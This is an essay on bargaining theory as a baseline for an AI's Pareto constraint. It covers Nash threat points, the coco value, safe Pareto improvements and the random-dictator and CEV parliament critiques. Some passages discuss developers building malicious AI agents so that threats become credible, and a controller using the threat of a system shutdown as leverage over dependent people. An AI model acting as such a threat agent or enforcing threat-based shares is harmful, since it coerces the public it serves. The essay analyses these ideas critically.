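Inaction from the previous step also gives very little protection to people who depend on the system. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car would have a welfare of 10 if he got home and 0 if the car stopped steering. Leaving him at the roadside fifty miles from home, with a welfare of 4, passes the test. So does nearly everything else the car could do to him. The hospital's patients have just as little protection once nobody else can order their drugs. The car's maker can raise the passenger's baseline above 0 by building a safe fallback, such as driving to the nearest town and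 stopping there, and defining "nothing" as that fallback. If the fallback would put him at 7, leaving him at the roadside fails the test.

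## What each party could threaten as the baseline

The threat point is what each party would have if talks failed and everyone carried out their threats. It accounts for the harm that people, companies and governments can do to each other on purpose, whereas the harm to a passenger when a self-driving car stops steering is unintended.

### Nash's formula

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave bargaining theory its standard account of how the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets without a deal, shapes the deal. Nash considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so what they would get without a deal, $d_1$ and $d_2$, was fixed and neither could make threats.

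Nash set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, which Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, restates in their modern form. The solution should be efficient. It should not change if somebody's utility scale gets a new zero or a new unit. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both people should gain the same amount. And if two people would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable. Only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the gains:

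$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product and rescales both utilities so that this deal is at (1, 1) and disagreement is at (0, 0). No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The proof then enlarges the set of available deals to a square that is symmetric between the two parties and still has no total above 2. Symmetry and efficiency pick out (1, 1) from this square. Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, it is the solution there too.

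In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under the formula, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because the swap would be the same if all of Jack's numbers were multiplied by ten. Like the Pareto constraint, the formula doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

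The formula is simplest when two people split 100 units of something that both value in proportion to the amount. The first person's share is then

$$x_1 = 50 + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

and the other gets the rest.

| Fallbacks if talks fail | Gain from agreeing | Split |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100 | 50 / 50 |
| (20, 0) | 80 | 60 / 40 |
| (40, 0) | 60 | 70 / 30 |
| (0, −40) | 140 | 70 / 30 |
| (−10, −40) | 150 | 65 / 35 |

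You gain half a unit for each unit you add to your own fallback or take off the other person's. In the third row, the first person may have spent years building a business that earns 40 without any partner. In the fourth, the same person has found a way to make the partner lose 40. The first person gets 70 in both cases. The last row shows that making a threat can benefit you even if carrying it out would hurt you, as long as it would hurt the other side more.

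The choice of fallback alone still doesn't determine the split. Nalebuff points out that Nash's conditions can give different answers depending on whether we measure a deal by what each side gains over no agreement or by what each side gives up compared with its ideal. In his example, Abe and Bea share one serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, and Abe is full after two-thirds. Nash's conditions give each of them half when applied to gains, but give Abe a third and Bea two-thirds when applied to sacrifices.

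Nalebuff met the same problem when his company negotiated with one 2,000 times its size over how to split a $5 million saving. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that the money mattered so little to it that an even split would give it a much smaller gain in utility than Nalebuff's company. Nalebuff's side answered that if the money mattered so little, the larger company should find it easy to give up the $4 million.

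### Choosing threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's earlier bargaining theory to situations where the parties can threaten to hurt each other. Each party first chooses what it will do if talks fail. These two choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then reach the deal that Nash's formula selects. Since both know this, each chooses the threat that will lead to the best deal for itself.

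The calculation becomes easy if the parties can pay each other and value money equally at the margin. Let $M$ be the largest total they could earn together. Splitting the gain over the disagreement point evenly gives the first party

$$x_1 = \frac{M + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Neither party can change $M$, so the first party wants $d_1 - d_2$ to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible. Each therefore picks the threat that maximizes its own payoff minus the other's. A party will accept losing 10 if the threats are carried out, as long as the other loses 11.

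*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers a day and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and Vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
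| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The vendors earn the most in total, $680, when Vendor 1 goes to the beach and Vendor 2 goes to the airport. If they can't agree, both go to the beach, and Vendor 1 earns $300 and Vendor 2 earns $100. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, because Vendor 1's lead over Vendor 2 would grow if Vendor 2 went to the airport instead and shrink if Vendor 1 did. They gain $280 by agreeing, so each should get $140 more than the fallback. Vendor 1 therefore pays Vendor 2 $160 to go to the airport, which leaves Vendor 1 with $440 and Vendor 2 with $240.

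Kalai and Kalai call this result the cooperative-competitive, or "coco", value. They split any such game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they agree about what to do. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value is the best result of the cooperative part plus the result of the competitive part when both play it well. Here that is (340, 340) plus (100, −100).

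Their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), shows that several earlier solutions, including Nash's, agree with this value when two players can make payments to each other. As a baseline, the value is limited because it requires binding agreements, side payments and players who care only about average money. Subtracting one person's payoff from another's also requires a common unit, which a Pareto constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. The formula covers only two players, although *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a more general value that gives the same result for two players.

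### Getting paid for a rumour

The threats in the hot-dog example are mild because they are ordinary business. Suppose Vendor 2 could also spread a rumour that all the town's hot dogs are contaminated. Vendor 1 would then earn nothing wherever the carts stood, and Vendor 2 would earn only $40 from loyal regulars.

Vendor 2's best threat is now to spread the rumour, even though doing so would be a foolish way to make money. If talks failed, Vendor 2 would be $40 ahead of Vendor 1 instead of $200 behind. The fallback drops to (0, 40), the gain from agreeing rises to $640, and the split becomes $320 for Vendor 1 and $360 for Vendor 2. Vendor 2 earns $120 more a day without ever spreading the rumour.

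The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects to the coco value because, if everyone expects to split gains this way, everyone has an incentive to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes" for use only in negotiations. For example, a player who gains an option they are indifferent to using, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it.

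Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of conditions, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the condition that gaining an option should never leave a player with less. Kalai and Kalai defend it as a rule for an arbitrator, who wants people to reveal all their options so that the total can be as large as possible. In one of their examples, a player can give up $1 to bring the other player $3. If she reveals this option, the arbitrator has her take it and has the other player pay her $2, so both end up with $1 instead of nothing. It makes sense to reward her, but the condition treats the rumour the same way, which is a problem.

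Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time. So it can be reasonable for an extra option to leave a player worse off. It may make sense to concede a lot to someone whom bad luck has locked into harming you, but that doesn't mean you should concede as much to someone who could easily do something else.

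Diffractor proposes that the fallback include only actions each party would want to take if talks failed, given what the other would do. In game theory, a pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player would want to change theirs alone. Diffractor prefers the broader correlated equilibrium, in which players may also follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, as long as neither would gain by ignoring it.

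This removes the reward for the rumour. With talks over, Vendor 2 would earn $40 by spreading it and at least $100 at the beach. No equilibrium therefore includes the rumour, the fallback stays at (300, 100), and the split returns to $440 and $240.

This approach works less neatly in other games. Chicken has two equilibria, one in which the first driver swerves and one in which the second does, and each driver wants the fallback to be the one in which the other swerves. Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group would get on its own, because that depends on whether the others unite, split into teams or fight each other. Diffractor's later work on the ROSE value aims to resist threats more thoroughly, but the 2022 post that introduced it is about agents who reason carefully about bargaining, and few people, and perhaps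 few AIs, do that.

Commenters on the earlier post also pointed out that a player who can choose a policy in advance may do well to become the kind who carries out threats. Players would also have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. Vendor 2, for example, could let an agent that enjoys spreading rumours negotiate for it, which would make the threat genuine. Few people can choose what they enjoy, but AI developers have a good deal of control over what their systems pursue. A rule that ignores bluffs but counts threats made out of sincere malice would therefore give developers a reason to build malicious systems.

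### Is a threat a claim?

The political philosopher John Rawls rejected this approach to fairness in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that dividing things according to people's threat advantage isn't a conception of justice, because principles of justice have to rank people's claims on grounds that don't depend on their power to intimidate and coerce.

Rawls had in mind an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used Nash-style reasoning to divide playing time between two musicians in adjoining rooms who can hear each other. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Matthew would rather have both playing at once than silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has the better threat, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Rawls thought it obvious that preferring noise to silence doesn't entitle anyone to more evenings.

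The usual reply is that a party that could get more by breaking an agreement will eventually break it. Buchanan makes this argument about stability in his example of disarmament, and Posner and Weisbach make it in their defence of climate treaties.

The reply is a good argument for a floor, but a weaker one for any particular division above it. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and one could get 40 alone while the other could get nothing. Stability requires that the first party get at least 40, which an even split satisfies. Nash's formula gives it 70. The extra 20 needs another argument, such as an appeal to what hard bargainers would agree on. Stability also doesn't support counting threats that a party would regret carrying out, like the rumour, unless the party can bind itself to carry them out.

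Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly. A party can carry out its threat one day at a time while it waits for the other to give in, much as a union can extend a strike by another week.

*Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) lets groups threaten to leave and make their own arrangements. It treats what a group could get alone as a minimum that the agreement must give the group, and doesn't subtract it from anyone's payoff the way Nash subtracts the disagreement point. Suppose three people divide 120 and nobody has anything to fall back on alone, so each gets 40. If two of them could get 70 together without the third, the division stays the same because they already have 80. If they could get 100 together,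 the division becomes 50, 50 and 20. But if one person alone could get 30, the ordinary Nash formula gives that person 60 and the others 30 each, even though 40 was already more than that person's fallback.

A designer could treat individual threats the way Ray and Vohra treat group threats. The AI would then give each party at least what it could get by fighting and divide the rest on some other basis. Strong parties would have no reason to reject the agreement, and a party already getting more than that minimum would gain nothing from a new weapon.

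Real bargainers seem to behave somewhat like this. In *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013), Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich had volunteers bargain over sums of money with a series of opponents. Both sides knew the sum and both fallback payments, which were unequal and changed from round to round. They made simultaneous demands in one version and bargained freely in another. The sum was four times as large in some sessions as in others.

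In theory, an extra dollar of fallback should bring people who care only about average money about 50 cents more in the deal. Shares moved in that direction, but by far less than predicted, for both kinds of bargaining and both sums. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that concern for the other person's payoff can explain the gap, while risk aversion can't. An AI that predicted human agreements from Nash's formula would therefore overestimate how much people tend to concede to strong parties, at least for stakes the size of a laboratory payment, and nobody can run the same experiment with the stakes of a war.

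### Whoever controls the system

Powerful AI could make fallbacks much less equal. Suppose a developer and the public could together gain 100 from a system. At first the developer needs customers, electricity and legal permission from the public, so both sides get nothing without an agreement and the formula gives each of them 50. Later the system can earn 60 for the developer without the public's cooperation, so the formula gives the developer 80 and the public 20. If the system could also disrupt banks and power grids, causing the public a loss of 50, the fallbacks would be 60 and −50, and the formula would give the developer 105 and the public −5.

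In that last case, the public gives the developer 5 out of what it had before and receives none of the gains. The deal is still a Pareto improvement over the threat point, because the public ends up at −5 instead of −50. An AI bound only by a Pareto constraint with this baseline could enforce a worse deal, down to −50 for the public.

The developer can make a threat without a weapon. Once a hospital has let an AI take over its drug orders, anyone who controls the system, or the computers it runs on, can threaten to switch it off. Suppose the shutdown would cost the developer 10 in lost fees and the public 30 in missed treatment. If the two would have split a gain of 100 equally with fallbacks of zero, the threat moves the split to 60 for the developer and 40 for the public. Some baselines treat inaction as harmless, but here it is a source of bargaining power that grows as people come to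 depend on the system.

Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which ends the talks for good, from an inside option, which is what a party gets while the talks are stuck. For a married couple, divorce is an outside option and staying married without much cooperation is an inside one. A company whose system keeps earning money during negotiations has a strong inside option. It can also be patient, which Muthoo counts as a separate source of bargaining power. He thinks greater patience is why rich countries often get better terms than poor ones in trade talks.

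The threat point therefore depends heavily on the date of the bargain. A government has a strong fallback while it can still refuse permits, cut off electricity or seize a data centre, but it may lose that fallback once a system can operate without its help. A threat point could protect the public fairly well if measured early but leave them almost nothing if measured late.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, consider the same problem over a longer period, asking whether people with very different values could still reach a future that most of them regard as good. Trade gives some grounds for hope, because groups often want different things and each can give up what it cares little about. But they see two serious obstacles. If power is too concentrated, most groups have nothing to trade with. And some groups might threaten to create whatever others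 find most abhorrent to extract concessions. Even if such threats usually worked without being carried out, the few that were carried out could destroy a lot of value.

A threat point doesn't always lead to the worst outcome it allows. In the earlier example of A, B and C, the threat point of (9, 1, 1) permitted all four options, including Y, which is the best for A and the worst for B and C. An AI using Nash's formula would choose the option with the largest product of the three people's gains over the threat point. That product is 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 for W, 60 for X, 24 for Z and 5 for Y. The AI would therefore choose W, which gives B 9 and C 7, much more than either could get from any option the no-AI path permits. It would choose Y only if A controlled it and the Pareto constraint was the only rule it followed. The low baseline is dangerous mainly because it leaves so much to whoever makes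 the choice.

### Improving on a fight without predicting it

Threats sometimes fail because both sides can commit themselves to incompatible demands. Muthoo gives the example of governments that make public promises before trade talks so that backing down will be harder. If several governments do this, there may be no deal they can all accept.

Some researchers have looked for ways to make such failures less destructive without first deciding who should get what. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a representative it trusts, who can either send the army to demand the desert or yield it and defend only the country's existing borders. If one demands and the other yields, the one that demands gets 2 and the other gets 0.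 If both yield, they get 1 each. If both demand, they go to war and get −3 each.

The countries could also send their leaders without armies. If both leaders demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1. Neither country will normally do this, because an unarmed country risks being invaded.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that each country instruct its representative to send only a leader, provided the other country gives the same instruction. The representatives must also treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as being as bad as war, for example because their pay depends on it. The new game then has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it the same way.

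| What the representatives would have done | Worth to the countries | What they do instead | Worth to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands, unarmed | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands, unarmed | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | Both yield, unarmed | 1, 1 |

In every row, both countries do at least as well as they would have by default, when their representatives have ordinary instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement on the default. To know that the change is safe, the countries need only assume that their representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries don't need to know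 what the representatives would have done by default, or even how likely war was.

The representatives have to act as if a clash were still terrible. If they knew it was harmless, both would always demand, and each country would get 1. Aliceland would then do worse than under the default if Bobbesia would have yielded and left Aliceland with 2.

A safe Pareto improvement is attractive for a Pareto constraint because it deals with the hardest part of the threat point, which is predicting a conflict that everyone hopes to avoid. It also protects people in each possible outcome, not only on average. But it carries over the distribution that the default would have produced. Suppose Aliceland's representative makes a demand 90% of the time and Bobbesia's does so 20% of the time, independently. By default the countries average 0.98 and −0.42. With the new instructions they average 1.70 and 0.30.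 Each gains 0.72 because there are no wars, and Aliceland stays 1.40 ahead. If Aliceland's advantage came from a reputation for ruthlessness, the reform preserves that advantage in full.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which summarizes a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives a plainer example. Two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory agree to a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Nobody dies, and an army with an 80% chance of victory gets an 80% chance of the land.

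DiGiovanni and colleagues address two gaps in the original idea. A given default usually has many safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Each party also needs its own reason to take part. The paper imagines AI systems that can read each other's code and use their own code to make commitments. Each system first works out what would happen by default. If the result is bad for everyone, it offers a set of better outcomes it would accept instead, and the systems move to an outcome that is in every set.

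Offering to reduce the harm from failed bargaining doesn't weaken anyone's position, because the systems bargain exactly as they would have otherwise. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about the systems' beliefs, each has a reason to make offers that guarantee everybody an outcome at least as good as their least favourite efficient deal. The result requires that the systems commit at the same time and that each can be sure of the others' commitments.

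That guarantee matters a lot when the alternative is annihilation. In their example, two nations are dividing a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 50. Each nation's least favourite efficient deal gives the other everything, so the guarantee is 0 instead of −50. It prevents catastrophe but can still leave one side with nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues think the method could matter because early AIs with very general abilities might still be bad at bargaining, and two capable systems that reason differently might make incompatible demands.

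### Paying for strength

Each of these methods starts from what the parties could do to each other, so people's shares depend on their power. Two people with equal needs who contributed equally to a project can end up with very different amounts because one of them could do more damage. Some philosophers accept this because they think morality is whatever rational people would agree to given their actual strength, so the stronger person hasn't taken anything the weaker one was owed. Anyone who rejects it, as Rawls did, needs a fallback that doesn't depend on strength, such as giving everyone an equal chance to decide the outcome, or a set of protected rights.

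An AI that used the threat point as its baseline would turn the likely result of a fight into a standing entitlement and enforce it, with no risk to the stronger side. In an ordinary negotiation, the strong often settle for less than they could take because their threats might fail, their victims might resist, and their allies might desert them. The AI would remove those risks. If people knew in advance that it would use this baseline, each of them would have a good reason to become as dangerous as possible before it calculated the threat point.

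## An equal chance of deciding, and people who want others harmed

Under the random-dictator baseline, everybody enters an imaginary lottery, and the winner alone chooses the outcome. People, or an AI acting for them, work out what each person could expect from the lottery and reject any agreement that gives somebody less. A general with missiles has the same chance of winning as a shepherd, so strength doesn't matter.

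If there are $n$ people and $x_j$ is the outcome that person $j$ would choose, person $i$'s baseline is the average value to them of everybody's choices:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_i(x_j)$$

Suppose three people have to divide a fortune, and each would take all of it if chosen to decide. Each values a share at its square root, because extra money matters less to the rich. The lottery gives each person a one-in-three chance of the whole fortune, which is worth 1, so the baseline is about 0.33. An equal split is worth about 0.58 to each, so all three prefer it to the lottery. The Nash bargaining solution also selects the equal split.

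This baseline doesn't require forecasting a world without AI or a fight, or comparing one person's welfare with another's. It guarantees everyone at least $1/n$ of the distance from their worst possible outcome to their best, because each of the $n$ people has a $1/n$ chance of deciding. That is a real protection when there are three people, but with eight billion it is practically nothing, and almost all of a person's baseline depends on what strangers would choose for them.

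### From moral theories to people

The lottery came to AI safety from moral philosophy. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. He imagined a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives a majority a reason to bargain with small minorities, and because no lottery is held, the person avoids the risk of acting on a fringe view by chance.

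In Bostrom's example, someone is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of happiness. They live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates trade their influence on other decisions for these donations.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare counts, 30% that pigs count but clams don't, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. If she followed her favourite theory, she would choose the pie. If she picked the dish most likely to be permissible, she would choose the clams. The delegates representing these views would probably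 settle on the curry, which few of them rank first but none strongly opposes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply bargaining theory to the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, using the random dictator as a disagreement point.

Newberry and Ord argued that their parliament resists fanaticism, meaning that a theory can't take over just because enormous amounts are at stake according to it. Its number of delegates depends only on its probability, so multiplying all its values by a thousand gains it nothing. It does gain, however, if the other delegates dread what it would choose. That rarely matters among the theories one person finds plausible, because moral theories seldom aim at harming each other, but it can matter among people, who sometimes want others harmed.

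Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, brought people into the parliament. He had proposed years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as their wishes would then agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should recognize that he wants box B.

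Even idealized people may disagree, so Yudkowsky later borrowed Bostrom's parliament in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. Delegates representing everyone alive would bargain over what the AI does. He expected this to protect strongly held minority views. Vegans, for instance, wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because once people had a superintelligence, most would gain little from hurting animals and would give way to a few who cared a lot.

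Yudkowsky also had to decide who gets a ticket. He chose people now alive, partly because everyone in current politics can recognize that group, and partly because idealized animals might want appalling things. A reader replied under the entry that a rich person could ask for weight in proportion to present influence, and a parent of many children could ask for weight on behalf of future generations. Equal tickets also take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the plan would need. Treating everyone alive as equal is attractive, but it still depends on a judgment about who is owed what.

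### A hell a hundred times worse than heaven is good

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg pointed out a more serious problem, that the parliamentary version gives extra power to anyone who wants other people hurt. He imagined a few fanatics who think everybody else is a heretic and want the AI to punish heretics as severely as it can. They sincerely believe it would be wrong to let heretics go unpunished, so their delegates vote for the worst punishment unless the others offer them something they prefer to a small chance of it.

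Yudkowsky restated the argument with numbers. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves, and the other 99% would choose a heaven that everyone enjoys. Let heaven be worth 1, nothing at all be worth 0, and hell be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's lottery is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 99% would therefore accept an agreement that gave them nothing, and the 1% could demand that the AI use every resource their way in return for not creating hell.

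More generally, if a fraction $p$ of people would choose hell and hell is $k$ times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worse than nothing whenever $p$ is above $1/(k+1)$. With $k = 100$, that threshold is just under 1%. With $k = 1{,}000{,}000$, it is about one in a million, or roughly 8,000 people worldwide.

The others may even accept being hurt. If hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth about −10,000 to an ordinary person, so a guaranteed punishment worth −5,000 is an improvement. Cederborg calls hell the maximum punishment and the guaranteed one the lesser punishment. He argues that the lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, so long as a clever AI could devise something far worse.

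In a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this problem was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use the random dictator as a baseline for negotiation. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem wasn't reliably smart enough to build the system, and that this might include him.

Removing the lottery brings back the problem it solved. In a follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines 51% of people who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always follows the majority would hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea rather than risk a civil war, but an AI that could do this safely would remove that deterrent.

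Adding up everyone's utilities also has a flaw, even if the AI first rescales them so that each person's utility varies by the same amount across the options. In Cederborg's example, Bob finds exactly one outcome acceptable and all the others equally worthless. If there are $N$ possible outcomes, rescaling puts Bob's favourite about $\sqrt{N}$ units above the rest. With $10^{24}$ outcomes, that is a trillion units. If eight billion ordinary people each rate Bob's favourite two units below some alternative, their combined loss is only 16 billion units, so the AI still chooses Bob's favourite over that alternative.

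### Rare, or likely to change their minds

Even a few true fanatics could matter, though some commenters on Cederborg's first post thought they were too rare because each has only one vote. The threshold $1/(k+1)$ falls as hell gets worse, and a powerful AI asked to hurt people could make $k$ very large. The argument also applies without religion, since the extra power goes to whoever most wants to hurt others, and a few sadists would have the same effect.

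One commenter raised a better objection, that $k$ might be small. Evolved creatures can suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but people with a superintelligence might be able to build minds that can feel happiness as intensely as suffering. If $k$ were 1, a 1% group of fanatics would lower the value of an ordinary person's lottery only from 0.99 to 0.98. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, and a fanatic who became dictator would have no reason to make his victims that way.

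The other hope is that fanatics would drop their wish on reflection. The AI is supposed to act on what people would want if they were wiser, and Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes someone who would change his mind in this way. Fred decides to murder Steve and claims he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. If the AI works out what Fred would think with less hatred, it finds that he would be horrified at his earlier self, so it doesn't count the murder as something Fred wants.

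This works because Fred already disapproves of his motive. Someone who thinks punishing heretics is a duty has no such disapproval for the AI to extend. New facts may change that person's mind, for example by showing that a religious belief is false, but they need not change a conviction that certain people deserve to suffer. One commenter who hoped that reflection would lead people to abandon such views put the chance at about 20%, and warned that his estimates weren't stable.

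The 2004 essay also had a protection that the parliament lost. A wish gained force as more people shared it and lost force as others opposed it, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to stop something than to make it happen. A hell that 1% wanted and 99% dreaded would simply have failed, and nobody would have had to pay the 1% to give it up. (He had already come to doubt, in the same essay, that these rules should be part of the AI's starting design.)

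### Dalrymple's lottery with a floor

Dalrymple answers the thirteenth problem on his list by applying the Nash formula, with each person's expected value from the lottery as their baseline.

If the winner of the lottery could do anything, malicious people would benefit from their malice here too, though not always as much as in Yudkowsky's example. Suppose 99 ordinary people and one fanatic have to decide how to use the future's resources. If a share $s$ goes to a heaven for the 99, each of them gets satisfaction $s$, and the fanatic gets $1 - s$ from using the rest his way. As dictator, he would take everything and add a hell for the others, because that would increase his satisfaction, though only negligibly.

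| How many times worse hell is than heaven is good | An ordinary person's lottery | The fanatic's share under the Nash formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (he takes everything but hurts nobody) | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's figure of 100, the baseline would allow an agreement that gives the fanatic everything. The Nash formula gives him only 2%, because it counts the gain of each of the other 99 people separately. But his share rises in step with how cruel he would be, until he gets the whole future.

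This calculation assumes that the fanatic wants resources and that others can buy him off. If he wanted only the others' misery, and valued each unit of it exactly as much as they minded it, no agreement could make both sides better off than the lottery would. In Yudkowsky's example, the ordinary people would then get −0.01.

When Cederborg raised this objection under the list, Dalrymple replied that the winner would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. A hell for heretics wouldn't qualify, because the heretics would be better off if nobody had built the AI.

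His proposal therefore uses two baselines. The no-AI counterfactual, in the sense that nobody builds a superintelligence, sets a floor that no winner may break. The random-dictator baseline then shapes how people divide the gains above that floor. If the world without superintelligence is worth 0 to an ordinary person, the worst a fanatic can do after winning is leave them at 0, and the lottery is worth

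$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

instead of −0.01. Cruelty earns the fanatic nothing as a threat, because the ordinary person's lottery is now the same as if he merely wanted everything for himself.

### Two people who block everything

The figure of 0.99 assumes that an ordinary winner could choose heaven. But under Dalrymple's rule, heaven must leave the fanatic no worse off too, by his own judgment, and he may think a world where heretics flourish is worse than one without superintelligence. Cederborg accepted that the clarification ruled out hurting heretics, but replied that it also ruled out helping them.

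He imagined two men, Gregg and Jeff, who each want heretics punished but define heresy differently, so that everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. Any action that improves someone's life is then a loss to Gregg or Jeff, who can veto it if no gift can make up for that loss. Anyone harmed by an action can also veto it, so in that case no Pareto improvement is possible.

A second form of the argument requires only one fanatic. Suppose Gregg cares less about heretics' comfort than about who is in charge. He thinks a very powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, that an AI neglecting this duty is evil, and that the world would be better with no superintelligence than with an evil one deciding its fate. If the AI punishes a heretic, the heretic falls below the baseline, and if it doesn't, Gregg does.

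Cederborg argues that the separate parts of Gregg's morality are ordinary. Many people think that some failures of duty make a person bad whatever else that person does, and many care a great deal about whether bad people end up in power. Gregg is unusual only in combining these views with a belief that heretics must suffer, and in refusing to trade. Among eight billion people, it would be surprising if nobody were like him. The hope that fanatics will change their minds also helps much less here than it does with the lottery, because each fanatic who changes his mind reduces the group's influence in the lottery, while the veto remains until the last one does.

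In the 2025 post, Cederborg claims that, for a large group of people, anything a clever and powerful AI could do, including nothing, would make things worse for someone. If so, the delegates in Dalrymple's lottery would have no options to choose from.

Whether doing nothing fails depends on what "nothing" means. If the baseline is a world with no superintelligence, never building one passes, because it leaves everybody at their baseline, including Gregg. Building the AI and leaving it idle fails, because Gregg then has to live with an AI that could punish heretics and doesn't. So the permitted set is empty only for a system that already exists, and a designer who finds this out before launch can still cancel the project. After launch, the system needs an instruction for what to do when every option breaks the rule.

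Dalrymple asked for a plan "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement, so he could decide that Gregg's objection doesn't count, but then he needs a principle for choosing whose objections do. Cederborg warns that leaving people out is also dangerous, because whoever loses the veto loses its protection. Suppose only Bob and Dave have a veto. Bob thinks half of humanity are heretics and insists on punishing them, while Dave only wants people's lives to go better on average. The only plans both would accept make life much better for non-heretics and much worse for heretics.

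### Twenty cakes

The veto is absolute only if nothing can compensate the fanatic. A commenter on one of Cederborg's posts tested this with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes they get minus any torture they suffer. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and each unit of torture a heretic suffers, and loses a point for each cake a heretic gets.

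If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, every heretic is 1 point better off. The fanatic gains 11 points and loses 9, for a net gain of 2. Nobody is tortured, and the result is a Pareto improvement even though the fanatic wants the heretics harmed.

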